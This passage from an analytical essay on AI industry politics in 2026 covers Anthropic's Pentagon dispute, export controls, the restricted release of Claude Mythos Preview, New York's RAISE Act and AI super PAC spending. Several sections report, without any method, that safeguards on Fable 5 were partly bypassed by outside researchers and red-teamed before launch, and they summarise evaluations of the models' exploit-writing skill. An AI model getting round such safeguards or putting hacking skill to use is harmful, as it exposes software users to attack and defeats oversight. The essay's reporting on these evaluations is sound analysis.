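Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after the blacklisting. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that American removals of the ChatGPT app almost quadrupled in a day. Claude had already entered the top ten after Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl three weeks earlier, so part of its rise had another cause. The one-day jump in removals is also weak evidence of a broader move away from ChatGPT, which has some 900 million weekly users.

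When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it noted the publicity Anthropic had received. It cited Amodei's remark to employees that the public saw them as heroes, with the app at "#2 in the App store now!", and a trade magazine's view that the lost $200 million might prove "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reproduces the passage.

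A race to the top needs customers to reward safety in this way. They could see that Anthropic had given up a contract, which would have been an expensive move for a company that only wanted to look careful. However, customers were responding to a visible sacrifice, and most restrictions never require a company to make one.

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same demands. Some, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Former heads of the armed services, a group of Catholic theologians and 149 former judges also filed in support, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The docket shows only one brief for the government, from Thayer. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over her company's deal. Despite this opposition,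 OpenAI and Google still worked with the Pentagon.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned whether politics had driven the Pentagon's decision, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, criticised the Pentagon for arguing in public. In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to limit both disputed uses. Such a law would largely settle the matter, because "all lawful uses" would then exclude those uses for every supplier, and no company would have to lose a contract for refusing them.

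### The export controls of summer 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic's business, this time because it thought the company's safeguards were too weak. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, including that of its own foreign employees, to Claude Fable 5, its best public model, and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers the same day.

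The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. At a congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said other agencies had not reviewed the export control order and were not required to.

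Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day, 19 days after it went offline. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributing the decision to a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands.

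There is no public evidence that this was more retaliation, though some readers will suspect it. The stated grounds were different, and the government relented once it had security commitments, which Hegseth's "final" decision did not allow for. But because the government has been secretive about its reasons, retaliation is hard to rule out, and outsiders cannot judge how serious the jailbreak was.

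The controls worked quickly as enforcement, and losing its best public model for even a few hours could cost Anthropic more than the maximum fine under California's SB 53. But a government that can withdraw a model without publishing its evidence can also do so for bad reasons.

### Gulf money and the price of a principle

Anthropic had made a different choice when it needed capital. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi Arabia as an investor, reportedly on national security grounds. In July 2025 WIRED published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was "not thrilled about it", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest,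 and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

Amodei still opposed building large AI data centres in the Gulf, because whoever controls the hardware gains power over the technology. He also wanted investors who would have no control over the company. Qatar's state fund joined a funding round that September. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, two weeks before Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

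The two decisions are compatible if one thinks that taking an autocrat's money does less harm than helping a democracy spy on its citizens. A simpler possible explanation is that Anthropic gave way where refusing would have been expensive. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1% of the company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and 0.15% of the figure seven months later. The Gulf's capital was perhaps a thousand times the contract's annual value.

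When Anthropic refused the Pentagon, it knew it risked losing more than the contract, because Hegseth had already threatened to apply the label. The contract's small size alone therefore can't explain its decision. But the company was also growing fast enough to replace customers it might lose, and investors valued it at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The government told Lin that this rise showed the company had suffered little. Lin answered that her order had been protecting it since March.

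A company can therefore keep a restriction that loses it a buyer, at least when it has many other buyers and a court stops the government from driving them away. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could bar a start-up from military work for refusing the same term. If the start-up earned half its revenue from defence contractors, it might run out of money before its appeal was heard.

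## Claude Mythos Preview, a model withheld as too dangerous

On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after giving up the Pentagon as a customer by refusing its terms, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to most of its other customers. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that a general release would be dangerous. The company was giving a safety warning, but it was also telling the market how powerful its models had become, and critics soon accused it of using fear to sell them.

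### Who could use the model, and who paid

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) attributes the skill to general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other developers' models would probably acquire it too.

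Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before that happened, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. It planned to release similar models to everyone once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software |
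| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5, a new Mythos-class model with safeguards; Glasswing members, to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals, at three levels of access |

The launch partners were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic chose the participants and offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that they would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. These prices were five times those of Anthropic's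 Opus models.

A bank that competes with JPMorganChase also benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in software that both banks use. But that competitor could not use the model to check its own private code unless it was among the 40 or so organisations that Anthropic did not name. Security companies outside the project had a further disadvantage, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to work with such a model months earlier.

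ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that Anthropic did not identify the organisations it added in June either. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That would be a good reason to choose them, but without the names outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic also considered their value as customers.

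### Fear as a sales pitch

Anthropic faced this accusation before Mythos. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who wrote in October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means companies bending regulation to their own advantage, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups.

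Mythos strengthened the argument that warning about a model's dangers also helps the company selling it. A company that says its model could threaten banks and power grids is also telling investors and buyers how capable the model is. Few people can check the claim, because the danger gives the company a reason to keep the details secret. Restricting access makes the model scarce, which supports a high price, and companies whose competitors have it will want it too. The company can also cite the danger when it asks for new rules, which it can afford to follow more easily than its challengers can. It benefits in these ways even if it sincerely believes the warning.

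Several critics made parts of this argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling "a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya questioned whether exclusive access mainly benefited the corporate partners, according to Shortform, which summarises podcasts. Quartz had complained in January that Dario Amodei was asking society to restrain a technology "his company is racing to sell".

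In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used Mythos as his main example of why the United States should require outside testing of models above a certain level of training compute. He wanted the government to be able to block any of these models that posed unacceptable risks.

The critics have interests of their own, which are a reason to check their argument but don't refute it. Altman, who runs Anthropic's closest competitor, conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. He also wrongly described the $100 million as money going to Anthropic, when Anthropic had offered it to its partners in free use. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Sacks and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles, which also have a stake in regulation.

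### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic defends itself against the charge of regulatory capture by saying that it has asked for rules that burden itself. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

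This answer is convincing for small start-ups, but less so for a company just large enough to challenge Anthropic. If outside testing cost every large developer $20 million a year, a developer with $65 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it on the tests, and one with $500 million would spend 4%. The rule might still be worth having, but it would favour the larger company.

Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. He warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that license drivers, would make models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. However, developing a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant. Amodei's own comparison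 is to the agency that certifies American aircraft. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, though probably more because of development costs than regulation.

The other part of the defence is that Anthropic lost money by withholding the model. It must have lost some, because it sold no Mythos-class model to the public for nine weeks, but the loss may have been smaller than it looks. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected to have enough capacity to keep the model in ordinary subscriptions for no more than two weeks. If computing power was already scarce in April, Anthropic could serve customers of its other models with the machines Mythos would have needed. Its annualised revenue still climbed to $47 billion by May.

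### What outsiders found

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. They published digital fingerprints of some unpublished findings so that outsiders could later confirm that Anthropic already had those findings in April.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the British government's own tests, run by its AI Security Institute. One was a simulated attack on a company's network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model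 would succeed against a well-protected one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates writing exploits from finding vulnerabilities. On about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for far more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

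The maintainers of curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it worked better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, though Mozilla took part in Glasswing.

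Security experts also differed in emphasis. Kemba Walden, the former US national cyber director, published a warning titled *Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI can hack nearly anything and we aren't ready*. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, told Fortune (2026) that the stories AI companies tell can be exaggerated, though he was optimistic that security would improve.

Anthropic was therefore right that the model was a large advance, at least in writing exploits. Its more dramatic claim about the number of vulnerabilities is weaker evidence of a new ability, because that number also depends on how much money people spend looking for them.

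### How soon OpenAI caught up

Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. By 5 May, four weeks after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos on a range of tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the AI Security Institute had found that the two models performed at a similar level.

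Epoch AI later concluded that these comparisons understated Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, because some used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On Epoch's own measure, GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend and roughly four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos, so Anthropic's estimate was still too long.

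OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave verified defenders fuller access. According to CyberScoop, its Daybreak programme added a third, more permissive model for specialised work such as authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. So OpenAI also restricted its most dangerous capabilities to approved customers, despite Altman's joke about the bomb shelter. The main difference was that OpenAI offered everyone a safeguarded version sooner.

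GPT-5.5's release did not cause a wave of catastrophic attacks. This suggests that Anthropic could also have sold a safeguarded model earlier, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened without safeguards.

In the race model, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic withheld Mythos when it believed it was at least six months ahead, and sold a similar model about five weeks after the reports that OpenAI was close behind. This sequence fits the race model, though Anthropic attributed the release to improved safeguards.

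### What Anthropic sold nine weeks later

The timing is awkward for that explanation. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards that a general release would need. A week later it released Fable 5 and described the model's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release".

Anthropic said afterwards that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so a version of them must have existed on 2 June. The company may still have been waiting for the results. It may also have meant that it lacked safeguards that were both strong and precise, since Fable 5's safeguards blocked many harmless requests. Either way, the 2 June post gave readers little reason to expect a public release within days.

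As a safeguard, separate AI systems looked for requests about hacking, most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days to help detect misuse, which some customers disliked. Before the launch, testers found no method that broadly defeated the safeguards, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. It was still twice as expensive as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

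Three days later the government imposed export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed some of the safeguards. Anthropic tested weaker models, including competitors', and reported that they could find the same flaws. Anthropic, which had spent two months warning how dangerous a Mythos-class model could be, had to persuade the government that this one was about as risky as models already on sale.

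Anthropic could consistently hold both positions, because one concerned the model without safeguards and the other the model with them. But the episode weakens the idea that warnings carry no risk for a company, because officials who believe a warning may act on it in ways that hurt the company.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had withheld a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs of text. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said people might use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam. OpenAI published only a small version at first, then larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post prompted Sacks's accusation in 2025, worked at OpenAI at the time.

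Many researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. In August 2019, two Brown University graduates published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI needed capital, though it had no commercial product to protect. It had created its for-profit subsidiary in March, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in July.

GPT-2 shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, as sceptics have reasonably recalled, but it is a poor guide to whether the danger from Mythos was real. OpenAI was guessing how people might use convincing text, whereas Anthropic had found specific flaws that software makers confirmed and fixed. In both cases, though, withholding the model kept its abilities scarce only briefly. Outsiders reproduced GPT-2 in about six months, and OpenAI came close to Mythos within weeks.

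### How to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one

Anthropic's warning about Mythos was largely true and also good advertising. Neither fact shows why the company gave it, because an honest company and a calculating one would both publicise a real danger that made their product look impressive.

Anthropic's internal records would be better evidence, because they could show whether its security staff recommended withholding the model before anyone considered the effect on sales, whether a shortage of computing power influenced the decision, and how the company chose its partners. The timing of the June expansion also deserves scrutiny. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) notes that it came a day after Anthropic disclosed a confidential filing for a stock-market listing. That could be a coincidence, since Anthropic had planned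 from the start to widen the project.

A company's warnings are more persuasive when they make it look incompetent than when they make it look powerful. Anthropic's admission that it had broken some of its own testing rules is a minor example. Withholding a model for months while a competitor sold a similar one and took its customers would also be persuasive. Anthropic was not in that position for long, because it released Fable 5 soon after OpenAI caught up.

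Anthropic's support for regulation is harder to judge. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the directive had not followed a transparent and fair process. If Congress creates such a process and an agency uses it to block a profitable Claude model, Anthropic will have to decide whether it still supports the law.

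## Political spending and New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is an early example of how developers treat the kind of law they say they want. State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, Alex Bores sponsored it in the State Assembly, and the legislature passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bores ran for Congress and lost after a political group funded largely by OpenAI's president and investors spent $8 million against him.

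### Three versions of the law

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) as Gounardes introduced it, the revised *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed, and the final terms in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Applies from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
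| Which developers have the most duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models | The same | Those with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | No such rule |
| Published documents | Safety protocol | Safety protocol | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
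| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Protection for employees who report risks | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 5% of the cost of training compute | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | 15% of that cost | $30 million | $3 million |

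For a developer that has spent $1 billion on training compute, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million under the original bill and $10 million under the version the legislature passed. Under the final law it is $1 million.

The most important provision removed from the bill was the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It would have let the attorney general ask a court to block a release even if the developer had followed all its own rules. Under the final law, she can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, for missing or misleading documents, or for failing to report an incident, but not just for releasing something dangerous. The ban's drawback was that the bill didn't define "unreasonable", so developers would have had to guess how a judge would view a risk that their own staff could barely measure.

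The final law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer incidents. Under the version the legislature passed, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Under the final law, a developer must report a theft only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied the weights of a model that can help make weapons, the developer would not have to tell New York until someone was hurt.

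Hochul's amendments also added duties. Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must register, name their main owners and pay for the office that oversees them, which can write further reporting rules. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls parts of the result "a marked departure" from California's law, which gives companies 15 days to report most incidents.

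Under the final law's new size test, a start-up that spends $1 billion on training before it has any customers is not a large developer until its revenue exceeds $500 million. It would have been one under the version the legislature passed. The start-up must still report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't. As in California, large developers can rewrite their frameworks, provided they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

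New York has had to build its enforcement staff from scratch. The oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration in November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul also launched a research centre where more than 80 scientists will test advanced models, because she did not want to "simply take AI companies at their word" (SUNY, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute*, 2026). But the act does not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models.

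### What developers said about the state bills

Sam Altman asked Congress in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful AI models. The following year, California's legislature passed SB 1047. Like the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it, the bill would have forbidden releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate such risks instead. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes.

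Developers became more supportive of the RAISE Act after its ban was removed. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position but worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, called it unworkable. After Hochul signed it in December, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support to the New York Times and repeated that they wanted a federal law. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, also welcomed the changes as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

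These statements suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic will accept disclosure requirements more readily than limits on what they may release. They don't show that lobbying removed the ban. Hochul had her own reason to copy a law California had already passed. OpenAI's preference for federal rules is consistent, though it is also convenient while Congress has passed none.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted an audit requirement that New York's legislators had dropped from their own bill a year earlier. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei's legislative proposals of November 2026 also include outside audits. In an essay published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on superintelligence but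 named no role for government, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*.

### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future, the biggest network of super PACs in AI, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. Brockman and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, and NOTUS (2026) also lists the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

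In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). In July, the writer Molly White counted $75.8 million in Leading the Future's three super PACs in her newsletter, Citation Needed (2026). The larger figure includes money raised by nonprofit groups, which can keep their donors secret.

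Brockman's donations make OpenAI's position unclear. The company expressed support for the signed law, while its president's money helped pay for attacks on the law's sponsor. Brockman may have disagreed with his colleagues, or OpenAI may have gained by looking cooperative while somebody else made an example of Bores. The public evidence is consistent with either explanation, and it would be a mistake to treat the network's views as official company policy.

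The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded its nonprofit arm, Public First Action. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had ruled out using the first donation for political advertisements, which many people had expected it to fund. The July announcement by Anthropic (2026) extends the restriction to state and local elections as well as federal ones.

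The restriction probably matters less than it appears. If Anthropic's money pays for research and public education, the group can save other donors' money for elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

### The campaign against Bores

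Bores ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. His AI bill had angered Leading the Future, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026). *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the network had spent $1.1 million on attacks by mid-February and that Public First's Democratic arm answered with $450,000. Stan puts the final sums at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used election records to reach a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries that year.

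The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reports that Bores came second in the 23 June primary, with 35% to Lasher's 39% when most votes had been counted. In his concession speech, carried by WYSU (2026), Bores said the "AI oligarchs" had set out "to make people afraid to stand up to them" and had failed.

The result is poor evidence that Leading the Future's money decided the race. Bores had nearly twice as much outside AI money on his side as against him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about it had another candidate, and he was Nadler's chosen successor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Leading the Future's advertisements may have lost Bores the four points he needed, but they may also have turned a little-known state legislator into a national figure who could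 come second in a crowded field. Comparing voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who didn't, before and after they ran, would be one way to find out.

Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure. He also called the race exceptional because it was the first in which the two camps had directly opposed each other.

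### The November elections

In July CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and two had yet to face voters. Every candidate Public First had backed, except Bores, had won.

But a group can raise its win rate by supporting people who would win anyway. White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which the AI groups modelled themselves, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge found in late October that 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Spending on a safe seat may still earn a future lawmaker's goodwill, but a win there is not evidence that the group can change a result.

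Leading the Future lost its biggest bet on a competitive race in the general election. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans in close races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a national swing could explain those defeats even if voters did not react to AI money. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

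The spending might also deter lawmakers from sponsoring similar bills, an effect that election results can't measure. Illinois's governor still signed one, SB 315, a month after Bores lost, but there would be no such record of bills that lawmakers were too afraid to introduce.

### What the public wants from regulation

In a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

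These are large margins from reputable pollsters, but the questions were about regulation in general. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not China, and mentioning China might have reduced support.

Poll results on a bill depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported SB 1047. Its question mentioned safety tests and liability for catastrophes. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support that month after telling people about companies leaving the state and fines on start-ups. Most respondents presumably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster told them.

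Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November 2026. These votes are stronger evidence of voters' views on data centres than a poll, though people can vote against a data centre without having any opinion on incident reports.

### Would state rules help China win?

Leading the Future's leaders said in November 2025 that laws like the RAISE Act would slow American progress and help China take the lead in AI. OpenAI had made a related argument in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state rules and cited China's progress. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has made the same point against licensing models.

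The argument works only if the rules delay American developers enough to matter and delay their Chinese competitors less. China must also be close enough behind to take the lead because of the delay, and a Chinese lead must be worse than the harm the rules would prevent.

The RAISE Act's final version is unlikely to cause much delay. According to its text, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If a law had held Gemini 2.5 Pro back for the 22 days that its model card was late, the delay would have been less than a fifth of the four-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones, many of which are Chinese. The version the legislature passed could have caused a much longer delay, because a court could have blocked a release indefinitely.

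Supporters of a single national rule worry more about having fifty different state laws than about any one of them. So far the differences are manageable. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point". A company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by always reporting within 72 hours. The argument for a national standard would be far stronger if state rules conflicted, for example if one state required a safeguard that another forbade.

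The act also applies to Chinese developers, but only if they offer covered models in New York. Those that stay out of the state face Chinese rules instead, which require them to register public chatbots and control political content. Complying with them also takes time, but the rules do little to prevent the catastrophes that worry New York's lawmakers.

The short gap between American and Chinese models is the best support for the argument. It is harder to settle whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a serious accident, because that depends on what China would do with its lead and how likely the accident is. In the race model, enmity makes the leader less safe, so people who stress how terrible it would be to lose may be right about China and still make the race more dangerous.

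Amodei also wants the United States to stay ahead, but by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A longer lead would leave more room for caution, so chip controls and safety rules can support each other. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued the other side on China all year, according to Parekh. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Nvidia would like to sell those chips and Anthropic would like weaker Chinese competitors.

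### The attempts to override state laws

Preemption means using federal law to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had publicly opposed it because it did not replace the state rules with federal ones.

President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued an executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The government has to convince a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, or cut enough funding that the state gives way.

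The November elections made a broad federal ban on state rules less likely. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress, but Trump can veto it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance to agree on lighter rules.

Any compromise will have to settle whether federal rules are a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Amodei wants mainly a floor, while Leading the Future's national rulebook would be a ceiling. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. The RAISE Act already lets the state accept reports made under a federal standard if that standard is about as strict as its own. No such federal standard exists yet,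 so large developers must register with New York by 1 January.

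## The proposals of 2026 to slow AI development

California, New York and Illinois make large developers disclose risks, but none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models. In 2026 the developers began to ask for such a limit. They called this pacing, and it does not require a halt to training. In February, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that a company that stopped alone would let its least careful rivals set the pace. By the end of November it had adopted several delays and was asking for a law that would impose longer ones on everybody.

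### From a research paper to a resignation

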